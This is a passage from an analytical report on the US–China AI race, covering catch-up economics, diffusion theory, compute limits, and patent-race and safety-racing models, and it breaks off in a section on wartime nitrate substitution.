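Abiri also points out that American spending had not produced a durable lead. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of about 12 to 1. In figures Stanford published in 2026, the ratio was about 23 to 1. The American lead has lasted but hasn't grown in proportion to the spending.

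AI leads erode quickly compared with those in other industries. In Mansfield's sample, about 40% of patented products still had no imitator after four years. But AI advances so fast that a lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in capability.

### Why followers come close more often than they pass

Copying gets harder as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) models this for countries behind the technological frontier. In the model, a country far behind can improve quickly by adopting existing methods, but it slows down as it approaches the frontier. In the long run, every country grows at the same rate as the frontier but stays behind it by a distance that depends on factors such as education, institutions and access to credit.

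A simplified version shows what determines the distance. Suppose the leader improves at a rate of g a year. The follower improves at a rate of λ through its own inventions, and each year it also takes over a share σ of whatever gap remains. Its level, as a fraction of the leader's, then settles at

σ / (σ + g − λ)

as long as λ is no greater than g. In the table the leader improves by 20% a year.

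| Share of the gap the follower takes over each year | Follower's improvement from its own inventions | Where the follower ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% a year | 75% of the leader's level |
| 90% | 5% a year | 86% |
| 45% | 15% a year | 90% |
| 45% | 20% a year | level with the leader |
| 45% | 25% a year | ahead |

Doubling the speed of copying moves the follower from 75% to 86% of the leader's level. Faster copying alone can't take it past the leader, because copying contributes nothing once the two are level. To pass, the follower has to invent faster than the leader does.

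National incomes show a similar pattern, although income depends on much besides technology. Lin lists 28 economies whose income per person rose by more than ten percentage points relative to the American level between 1950 and 2008. Only Hong Kong finished above the United States. Germany, France and Italy had reached between 71% and 79% of the American level by 1980, and all three were lower in 2008. Japan was at 72% of the American level in 1980 and 73% in 2008, although Brezis and colleagues wrote in 1993 that it might be overtaking America.

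A country may also have trouble moving from copying to inventing. Acemoglu and colleagues describe earlier work in which large established companies profit from imitation and use their power to prevent the change. Yao's remark that Chinese teams are less willing to explore unproven ideas suggests a related problem in AI, though it is one person's impression.

Chinese AI models may lag steadily because their developers depend on the leader for ideas, as this account holds, or because they have fewer chips, as the view that compute decides the race holds. The lag fits both explanations about equally well. Both can also be true, since a laboratory with few chips can test fewer ideas of its own.

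To pass American developers, Chinese developers would need to make important discoveries faster with less compute, or benefit from a change in technology that made American compute much less valuable. They would also need to stop American developers from copying them. A shrinking lag would be weak evidence of this, because Chinese developers could also shrink it by copying American ones well. It would be much stronger evidence if a Chinese developer reached an important new capability first and American developers then failed for months to match it.

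## The view that using a technology widely matters more than leading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the question of who reaches the frontier gets too much attention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a technology with many uses gives the most power to the country that spreads it through its economy fastest, even if another country invented it. Michael Horowitz, who studies military innovation, makes a related argument about armed forces.

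### How a technology spreads through an economy

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every industry can use and which keep improving for decades. Their benefits come slowly because companies have to reorganise around them. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

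An older theory holds that power goes to the country that dominates important new industries and profits from them first. A set of reviews of Ding's book in Asia Policy (2025) lists textiles, steam engines, electricity and chemicals among the industries that earlier scholars concentrated on. Ding thinks the profits from dominating such industries matter less than modest improvements across the rest of the economy.

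In his account, engineering skill is the scarce input. A country needs many ordinary engineers more than it needs the very best ones, because it takes many people to adapt a new technology to particular mills, banks and hospitals. Producing those engineers takes schools and shared technical standards.

If a technology takes decades to spread, a short lag at the frontier matters little. Suppose the leader's economy adopts AI at a steady pace over 20 years. The follower starts seven months later, the average Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured, but needs only 15 years. The follower catches up two years and four months after the leader started, when each country has completed about 12% of its adoption. When the follower finishes, the leader has reached 78%. Real adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up, so the dates are only illustrative.

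### Three industrial revolutions

Ding's first case is Britain between 1780 and 1840. He gives most of the credit to iron machinery, which spread through many trades, and less to cotton or the steam engine. France had distinguished scientists and engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines. Ding takes this as evidence that widespread practical skill can matter more than elite science. He doesn't claim to explain the whole of Britain's rise. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a trade policy institute in Brussels, he said the book examines only how technology drove that rise, if it did.

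Between 1870 and 1914, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and led in much of chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make guns, then sewing machines, then bicycles. American colleges also trained many mechanical engineers. Ding's account suggests that a country can lead the most scientifically advanced industry of its day without becoming the leading economy.

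Japan is Ding's example of a failed challenge. By the 1980s Japanese companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but Japan never overtook America, as Lin's income figures show. Ding argues that this was because American companies used computers in more industries, helped by universities that trained many more software engineers.

The German case supports the theory best, because the country that led in the new science was not the one that gained most. The older theory can explain part of the British and American results, since Britain was inventive as well as skilled, and America still led in software and microprocessors in the 1980s. Other causes are also hard to rule out, such as America's huge home market and Japan's financial crash in the early 1990s. Ding also identifies the decisive technology of each period with hindsight, whereas someone in 1880 could easily have bet on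 dyes over machine tools. One reviewer in Asia Policy called his answer "provocative albeit unsatisfying".

The theory doesn't automatically favour China. Ding (2023), drawing on his article about China's "diffusion deficit", told the US Senate's intelligence committee that measures of innovation give a misleading picture of a country's growth prospects if it is much better at inventing than at spreading what it invents. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted under the heading *China vs. USA* (2026), he said he expected a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades to decide the contest between the two countries. If he is right about the timescale, nobody can check the prediction soon.

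### Which armed forces gain from an innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

Horowitz's best-known example is the aircraft carrier. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018), the British navy invented the carrier in 1918. But it was also the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, worked out that a carrier could serve as a moving airfield and strike on its own, and this changed naval warfare.

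Aircraft carriers were hard to copy even after everyone knew what they were for. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 China had been working on carrier operations for 20 years and was only beginning to get good at them. Most countries didn't try. According to a review of Horowitz's 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he found that they much preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers. So a follower that can't adopt an innovation may still be able to reduce its value to the leader.

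Who gains depends on which of the two demands is heavier.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A great deal | Little | Mostly major powers |
| Carrier warfare | A great deal | A great deal | Very few navies |
| Suicide bombing | Little | A great deal | Al-Qaeda, but not older groups such as the Provisional IRA |

An innovation that mainly costs money favours whoever is already rich, but one that demands reorganisation can favour a newcomer, because a successful organisation has more to give up. When Britain introduced the all-big-gun battleship in the early twentieth century, it made older fleets obsolete, including its own. Germany had fewer old ships to replace, so after a period of inferiority it could gain on Britain. This resembles the leapfrogging that Brezis and colleagues described, though their model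 is based on wages and experience.

Horowitz did not know in 2018 which kind of innovation AI would be. If training remained very expensive, rich countries would get further ahead. If most of the progress came from private companies, AI would spread quickly and being first would be less of an advantage. He thought the American armed forces could repeat the British navy's mistake. The American forces readily adopted Project Maven, a programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, because it did not change existing jobs or ranks. He blames bureaucratic resistance for their failure to fund the X-47B, an aircraft that could take off from and land on carriers without a pilot.

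### The several races China is running

Kyle Chan applies similar reasoning to AI. In his April 2026 testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, he says that America would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and artificial general intelligence. But he thinks China's policymakers, and its AI industry as a whole, are more interested in the races to make models efficient, get people to use them, and put AI into machines.

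Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token, so a large model costs less to run. They also use quantisation, which compresses models by storing each parameter less precisely. American developers use these methods too, but Chan says they are more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

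The race for users relies on open-weight models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that such models make it cheap to deploy AI in Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots. China's strength in manufacturing should help with robots in particular. According to a Harvard Kennedy School commentary, leadership in language models doesn't by itself put AI into factories, which also requires local governments that follow central guidance, state investors, manufacturers willing to try the machines and a large home market. This account gives the state a much bigger role than Ding's, which emphasises engineers.

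China's choice of which races to compete in is partly a result of its limited access to compute and capital, which Chan lists among the reasons alongside government policy. This fits Gerschenkron's account of latecomers finding substitutes for what they lack. But a developer that emphasises efficiency because it has few chips may just have no better option.

### What the adoption figures measure

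The case that China leads in adoption rests largely on downloads. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers have also based more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that people around the world, including in the United States, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models.

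Download counts are weak evidence of how much a model is used after someone downloads it. They also omit the most popular American models, which can't be downloaded. And they measure the supplier's success, while Ding's theory is about the country where the technology is used. For example, Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. That is a success for Alibaba, but any productivity gain goes to an American company.

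The figures for robots are more direct but small. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while China has hundreds of millions of workers. The carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are still experimenting with humanoids on their assembly lines. Chan says America's Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the leaders in self-driving technology, although American robotics companies may struggle to match the scale of Chinese manufacturing.

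Large US technology companies are spending far more than Alibaba. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Spending on data centres buys the capacity to serve users, but it doesn't guarantee that users will come, and many of them are in other countries.

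None of these numbers is a national adoption rate, so they don't establish that China is ahead. Chan himself says that American start-ups and established companies are spreading AI across the US economy. A proper comparison would require the share of firms and workers that regularly use AI, measured the same way in both countries, and an estimate of how much more they produce as a result. Surveys of use alone could mislead, since a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week and a factory that has reorganised around AI might each count as one user.

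Qian thinks many claims about Chinese advantages in AI have this weakness. She argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. China's "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy is an ambition until someone measures the results. Electricity is a resource, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and the national total doesn't show how much is available for AI. A few prominent researchers have returned from America to lead Chinese laboratories, but the general flow of talent is still towards the United States.

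Qian is concerned that Americans use such claims to argue against any slowdown in AI development. Her standard applies equally to the American figures, since the $650 billion was also only planned. Her criticism doesn't refute Ding's theory. If wide use decides the contest and China isn't ahead in wide use, the theory would favour America.

### Whether wide use also needs chips

The strongest reason to doubt that China can win through adoption is that every use of a model takes compute. Horowitz observed in 2018 that running a finished algorithm takes far less computing power than creating it. That is true of a single request, but a country that uses AI widely makes an enormous number of requests, and a model as large as Kimi K3 needs many chips to run at all.

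Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies together. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the ratio per person is more than 50 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference in what each population can use, because American companies serve customers worldwide and Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Even so, China's compute shortage is larger per person than in total.

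A limit on compute can undo the advantage of fast adoption. In the earlier example, suppose the follower has only enough chips for 30% of the work that AI could do in its economy. Its adoption reaches that limit after about five years and stops growing. The leader, which adopts more slowly but has plenty of chips, reaches 30% after six years and continues to increase its use of AI. The follower is ahead for less than four years. More chips or more efficient models would raise the limit, which is why efficiency matters so much to the Chinese strategy.

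Different uses need very different amounts of compute. A small model that checks parts on an assembly line may run on one cheap chip, whereas an AI agent that writes software for hours needs far more compute. China's emphasis on factories could therefore suit its circumstances, as long as small models can handle the most valuable uses.

Serving users also takes compute away from research, as Justin Lin's remarks about Alibaba suggest. A developer short of chips may have to give up progress at the frontier to win users. Releasing open weights eases this conflict because foreign users run the models on their own hardware, but those users' countries then get most of the economic benefit.

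### Capabilities that pay off at once

Ding's theory works best for benefits that build up over decades. Other benefits may come within weeks, as when a state is the first to have a model that finds flaws in a rival's software. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, many people in Washington worry that China could gain such an advantage in cyber capabilities if America lost its lead. Ding himself told the Senate that his argument concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

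Adoption still matters in these cases, particularly for defence. A model can find a software flaw in an afternoon, but thousands of companies and public offices then have to install the patch. A country that gets the model first but patches its systems slowly could remain exposed for months. An attack may need only one skilled team, so a lead at the frontier should be worth more to an attacker than to a defender.

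Open release helps Chinese models spread, but it could also deprive China of the benefit of having a dangerous capability first. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a conversation recorded just after Kimi K3 appeared, discusses whether Beijing could stop a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before its developer released the weights. If it couldn't, China would lose any exclusive use of the model on the day of release.

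An even larger exception would arise if a short lead in AI research let the leader pull further ahead permanently. The follower would then not have decades to catch up by adopting the technology widely.

### Who can lose the frontier and still do well

If Ding is right, a state can lose the race to the frontier without losing the economic contest, provided that it gets good models soon after the leader, has enough compute to run them and has enough engineers to put them to use. It doesn't need its own developers if it can use someone else's models, though it then depends on the supplier. A state at the frontier can also lose the economic contest if its companies and public services are slow to change. The British navy was similarly early to develop the aircraft carrier but slow to adapt to it, and lost its lead.

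Unlike a state, a company can't support itself on its country's productivity. Chan notes that closed models have brought American developers far more direct revenue than open models have brought Chinese developers. Price wars and free downloads may help Chinese manufacturers adopt AI cheaply while ruining the companies that train the models.

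## What economic models say about the weaker contestant

Economists have modelled such contests since the late 1970s, mostly as patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery gets the prize. In some models, the weaker side has a fair chance of winning, while in others it drops out at the start.

A contestant can be weaker because it has made less progress or because it has fewer resources. In most patent-race models, firms differ only in progress and can spend as much as they like. An AI developer short of chips is usually behind in both progress and resources, so many of the results apply to it only partly.

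### Races in which past work does not count

The simplest models come from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, and from Lee and Wilde (1980). Discoveries arrive at random. A firm that spends more can expect to succeed sooner, but its past work doesn't help, so a firm that has searched for five years is no closer than one that started this morning. If discoveries arrive at rate a for the stronger side and rate b for the weaker one, the weaker side is first with probability

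b / (a + b)

Applying this to AI requires an assumption about how compute affects research speed. One guess is that extra chips help less and less, so that speed rises with the square root of compute. If the leader has 16 times as much compute, as in the Institute for Progress estimate, it works four times as fast, and the weaker side has a 20% chance of being first.

One lucky discovery may not be enough. If the prize goes to the first side to make three discoveries, the weaker side's chance is

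0.2³ × (1 + 3 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.8²) = 5.8%

The three terms in brackets cover the cases where the stronger side has made zero, one or two discoveries by the time the weaker side makes its third. The answer depends heavily on how much compute speeds up research.

| Research speed rises with | Leader's advantage in speed | Weaker side's chance, one discovery | Weaker side's chance, three discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
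| compute itself | 16 to 1 | 6% | 0.2% |
| the square root of compute | 4 to 1 | 20% | 6% |
| the fourth root of compute | 2 to 1 | 33% | 21% |

These figures assume that both sides' speeds stay fixed, neither side gives up, and the winner takes everything. Most importantly, they assume no spillovers, so neither side learns from the other. If every discovery became public immediately, both sides would start the last stage at the same time, and the weaker side's chance would again be 20%, however many stages came before.

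The assumption about spillovers looks wrong for AI. If a leader always moved four times as fast as a follower that learned nothing from it, the follower would need a year to cover what the leader covered in three months, so its lag would grow by nine months every year. Chinese developers' lag has not grown nearly that fast since 2023. This is partly because both sides have kept adding compute, but spillovers probably explain some of the rest.

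### How a small lead can end the race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a contest without memory, where past research doesn't improve a firm's chances, is hardly a race because nobody can pull ahead. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and both firms gain experience at the same pace. The prize would cover the research costs of one firm, but not the combined costs of two firms that compete to the end.

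Suppose one firm starts a day before the other. Both lose money at first, but each would stay to the end once it had enough experience. The firm with the head start reaches that point first, and nothing will drive it out after that. The other firm would then have to leave, having paid for research that earned it nothing. It can foresee this, so it never starts, even though its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's.

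A firm can also lead in ways other than experience. Gilbert's (2006) survey of research on competition and innovation, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, describes a 1985 model by Harris and Vickers in which a firm can be unbeatable because it values the prize more, is more patient or can build up knowledge more cheaply. A developer with plentiful chips could therefore deter a rival that had made just as much progress.

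Fudenberg and colleagues found two ways competition can survive. One is luck. If the research has two stages, such as a preliminary invention and then a usable design, the firm that is behind may make the preliminary invention first and take the lead. The former leader may then quit.

Hidden progress also keeps followers in the race. In another of their models, each firm chooses in every period whether to advance by zero, one or two steps, and sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm two or more steps behind gives up. A firm one step behind sometimes advances by two, hoping that the leader has chosen a slower pace.

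Suppose the prize is worth 100, taking one step costs 8, and taking two at once costs 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. In equilibrium, the follower quits 76% of the time and takes two steps the rest of the time, while the leader takes only one step 40% of the time. The follower can draw level only if it takes two steps while the leader takes one, and it then wins half the time, so its overall chance of winning is about 5%. If firms could see each other's progress sooner, followers would quit at smaller gaps, until in the limit any lead would be decisive.

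In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), each firm's progress is private and changes at random, so a follower can't be sure how far behind it is, or even whether it is behind. AI developers are in a similar position because they see each other's released models but not the ones still in training.

Chinese developers have trailed for years without giving up, so the simplest version of the model doesn't describe them. The condition that the prize supports only one contestant is the most likely to fail. Several companies can earn something from models near the frontier, and a government may pay for a national developer that could never repay its costs in the market. But the condition may hold for individual companies. Where investors expect only one or two firms to make money, a visible lag could end a follower's funding well before it ran out of ideas.

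### Whether followers work harder

A follower that stays in the race may still put in less effort than the leader. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found this in a model with several uncertain stages, where both sides also try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, got much the same result with two stages. Small gaps tend to grow because the leader has more reason to spend. Its next success brings it close to the prize, while the follower's next success may only bring it level.

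Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reached a different conclusion by changing how knowledge works. In his model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at a given moment is

λu + γz^ψ

where u is its current effort, z is the knowledge it has built up, and λ and γ measure how much each of them helps. The exponent ψ determines whether extra knowledge helps more and more or less and less. If γ is zero, past work is useless and the race has no memory. If γ is positive, the leader's accumulated knowledge can produce the discovery without much further effort, so the leader eases off. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, although it may work less hard early on if ψ is above one.

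One of Doraszelski's examples is the race to sequence the human genome. When Celera challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera, which had started as the underdog, finished a draft in 2000. Doraszelski says Celera won, but the two announced their drafts together, and Celera had used the project's public data. His other example is Intel, which promised more efficient chips after the start-up Transmeta released one that used less power. Intel was behind on power use but was far richer than Transmeta. Neither case shows a poorly equipped follower catching up by effort alone.

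Other evidence is mixed. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies of real firms in which the firm that was behind tried to catch up, and treats this as support for models with accumulated knowledge. In a laboratory experiment, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of people invest in a race towards a target. Players invested most when they were level, less when they were ahead, and least when they were behind. Those who started behind were less likely to win. Players invested more in the round after they received a spillover, so outside help didn't make them complacent.

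These results concern how hard a follower wants to work. The firms in Doraszelski's model differ only in how much knowledge they start with, so a follower can always spend more if it thinks the effort worthwhile. But a developer that can't get enough chips can't outwork the leader however much it wants to, as Liang Wenfeng's reported remarks about DeepSeek suggest.

### Who has more to gain

Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that an established monopolist will usually outspend a newcomer on the next discovery because it has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 a year, and that if a newcomer patents a competing product, each firm will earn 30. The monopolist would then lose 70, while the newcomer would gain only 30. If the patent always goes to the firm that spends most, the monopolist will get it.

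Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found the opposite when spending improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee success. The established firm invests less than the challenger and makes the discovery less than half the time. As Gilbert explains, her result also depends on the new product making the old one worthless. If the old product earns 100 a year and the new one would earn 120, the discovery would add 120 to the challenger's yearly earnings but only 20 to the established firm's. The established firm has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning 100 a year until one of them makes the discovery.

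| | The old product still competes with the new one | The new product makes the old one worthless |
|---|---|---|
| The biggest spender always wins | The established firm has more reason to spend | Both have equal reason to spend |
| Research may fail | Depends on how well the old product competes | The challenger has more reason to spend |

Gilbert says that in one case the established firm may invest more than twice as much as the challenger, so uncertainty alone is not enough to favour a newcomer.

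AI development resembles Reinganum's case in that research is uncertain and a better model quickly takes the most demanding customers from an older one. But many customers keep using older or cheaper models, so a new model seldom makes the old ones worthless. The leading American developers also compete fiercely with one another, so they have much less to gain from not improving their models than a monopolist would.

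Gilbert also describes work by Boone on firms with different costs. When competition is aggressive, the most efficient firm values a further improvement most and tends to stay ahead. When it is mild, the least efficient firm values the improvement most and may catch up. A price war like the one in China should therefore help the strongest Chinese companies pull away from the weakest.

A follower with a good idea might also do better by selling it than by using it. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) showed that if firms can sell patent rights, the more efficient newcomer always wins the patent race. In AI, a start-up short of chips might license its method or sell itself to a company that has plenty. Its investors would do well, but the better-equipped company would end up with the technology. Export controls and national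 security rules make such deals much harder between American and Chinese companies.

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), by Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, models industries in which a follower must catch up with the leader before it can overtake. Firms that are level have a strong reason to innovate, because success lets them escape competition with an equal. Fiercer competition between level firms strengthens that reason, but it also makes catching up less rewarding for a follower.

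In a simplified version of the model, neither side can get more than one step ahead, and the stronger side makes discoveries four times as fast as the weaker one. Without copying, the stronger side leads 76% of the time, the weaker side leads 5% of the time, and they are level for the rest. If whichever side is behind can also copy, at three times the stronger side's pace of discovery, the stronger side leads only 22% of the time, but the weaker side still leads 5%. Here too, copying helps the weaker side catch up but not take the lead.

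### Gambling on risky research

A follower may do better with a long shot if ordinary progress will leave it behind. Luís Cabral's model in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses safe research and the follower chooses risky research.

Suppose a follower trails by 10 points and safe research is certain to gain either side 10 points. If both choose it, the follower stays behind. A risky project has a 25% chance of gaining 40 points and otherwise gains nothing. The average gain is still 10 points, but the follower now has a 25% chance of passing a leader that plays safe. Otherwise it ends up 20 points behind instead of 10, which makes no difference if second place is worth nothing. If being a close second is valuable, the gamble is much less attractive.

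The leader can respond by working on the same risky idea, so that both succeed or fail together and the leader keeps its 10 points. It can also pursue several risky ideas at once, while a developer short of chips may have enough for only one. A failed training run could then set that developer back a whole generation of models.

People do seem to gamble more when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) cite contest experiments in which participants often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. But if Yao Shunyu is right that Chinese teams are reluctant to explore unproven ideas, Chinese developers are not behaving like Cabral's follower, perhaps because they can't absorb a failed bet or because being a close second is still worthwhile.

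### Cutting safety

A follower can also try to save time by being less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

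Suppose each team knows the other's ability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can just beat it by choosing s − Δ. The follower gains from doing so if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which is the same as s > Δ / e. The leader therefore can't choose more safety than Δ / e without inviting the follower to undercut it. If Δ is 0.3 and e is 1, the winner's AI is safe only 30% of the time. If the teams mind losing half as much, the figure rises to 60%. The follower still loses, but its presence makes the leader less careful. This is close to Amodei's argument about how far American companies can afford to slow down.

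A laggard's own willingness to take risks depends on how much winning matters. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the laggard's chance of winning when neither side races is

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, Δ is the leader's advantage and σ is the uncertainty about how the technology will develop. For a given advantage, more uncertainty always improves the laggard's chance of winning. That chance is 12% if the advantage is twice the uncertainty and 27% if the two are equal.

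In this model, a weak contestant has good reason to be reckless when only winning has value, but much less when losing safely is worth half as much as winning. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, racing multiplies the laggard's odds of winning by e^B, where B is (1 − s)/σ and s is the level of safety it keeps. With the paper's value of 0.85 for s, and with σ at 0.5 and Δ at 1, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 15%. For that gain, it should accept up to a 23% risk of disaster if losing is worth nothing, but only about 3% if losing safely is worth half as much as winning.

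Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

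Participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, though the evidence is weak. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). It also came from an exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. An unsafe choice by the rival multiplied a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by about 1.8 to 1.9.

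The two players had equal resources, and each risked setting back only itself. A real AI accident could harm everyone, which gives a follower another reason to hold back but also means that others would bear some of the harm it causes.

A follower may also have to decide whether to deploy a system before understanding it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which contestants that wait learn more about a risky technology and can use it more safely, but give a rival time to use it first. A contestant has the most to lose by waiting if it thinks being second is as bad as an accident.

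### Slowing the leader down

The weaker side can threaten to slow the leader down instead of speeding up its own work. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and AI Futures Project have outlined how threats to sabotage or destroy data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

Sabotage would have to be very extensive to put the weaker side ahead. In the example at the start of this section, destroying half the leader's compute would raise the weaker side's chance of making the next discovery from 20% to only 26%. To make the odds even, the weaker side would have to disable fifteen-sixteenths of the leader's chips. Threatening sabotage makes more sense as a way to get the leader to agree to limits, because even partial damage would be expensive. Sabotage also invites retaliation against the weaker side, which has fewer chips to lose but may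 need every one of them.

### When the leader has reason to wait

In the older models, the leader slows down only if it is confident of winning. In several recent models, it may also slow down because advancing too fast could cause a disaster that ruins everyone. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

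In one model, two firms can each race, pause or choose any speed in between, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the most capable system gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. When the risk is low, both race forever. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. In a more cautious equilibrium, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. The follower always races.

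A follower could therefore close the gap because the leader had decided to wait. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety research moves half as fast as AI at full speed. Both firms would then gain more from slowing to the pace of safety research than from racing forever if the risk from racing is equivalent to more than about 10% a year. They may still race at risks somewhat above that level, because at intermediate risks either racing or keeping pace with safety research can sustain itself.

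Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm that can develop a model in secret for months can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result in *Racing to Ruin* for firms that cannot restart once they stop. Both firms stop at a predictable point if each can see immediately when the other stops, but they may continue until disaster if they find out slowly enough. Secrecy thus helps a follower in the 1983 patent race model but can hurt both sides when they share the danger.

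*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed. Even developers with little chance of winning could therefore make the race more dangerous by joining it.

These models are less informative about a shortage of chips. Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have the same top speed, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and lists this as a limitation. If the leader had a higher top speed, it could pause for longer and still recover its lead, so it would risk less by waiting. But a follower short of chips would also take longer to catch up.

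| What the model assumes | What the weaker side does | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Past work doesn't count and one discovery decides (Loury) | Keeps trying | Usually the faster side, but the weaker one has a chance of b / (a + b) |
| The race takes several discoveries, with no spillovers | Keeps trying | The faster side, more surely with each extra discovery |
| Experience counts, progress is visible and the prize supports only one firm (Fudenberg and colleagues) | Quits at once | The leader, even with a tiny lead |
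| As above, but progress is hidden or luck can reverse the order (Fudenberg and colleagues) | Competes while it is close | Usually the leader |
| There are several uncertain stages (Harris and Vickers; Grossman and Shapiro) | Works less hard than the leader | Usually the leader, by a growing margin |
| Knowledge builds up and both can spend freely (Doraszelski) | Eventually works harder than the leader | Either, after a longer contest |
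| The biggest spender always wins and the old product keeps its value (Gilbert and Newbery) | Gets outspent | The established firm |
| Research may fail and the new product makes the old one worthless (Reinganum) | Outspends the established firm | More often the challenger |
| Followers copy quickly but must draw level before passing | Copies | Often nobody, and rarely the slower side |
| Racing brings a high risk of shared disaster (Fudenberg and Koh) | Races while the leader pauses | Neither, if the leader waits long enough |

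## What happened to states cut off from a key input

In most of these models, the weaker side can buy anything it is willing to pay for, but states at war or under an embargo often can't. These states can be compared by what they lacked, what could replace it, how long the replacement took, and how the contest ended.

### Nitrate and rubber

Before the First World War, chemical works made explosives with nitric acid, most of which came from saltpetre, a natural nitrate from Chile. Chile still accounted for over half of the world's nitrogen production in 1913, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. The war became a stalemate in September 1914, and Germany's need for explosives soared. By the end of the year, the British navy had cut Germany off from Chile.

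Germany already had two ways of taking nitrogen from the air. One was to heat calcium carbide in nitrogen to make calcium cyanamide, a solid that releases ammonia when treated with steam. The other was the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia under high pressure. Chemists could turn the ammonia from either process into nitric acid. The chemical company BASF had opened the first Haber-Bosch plant, at Oppau, in September 1913.

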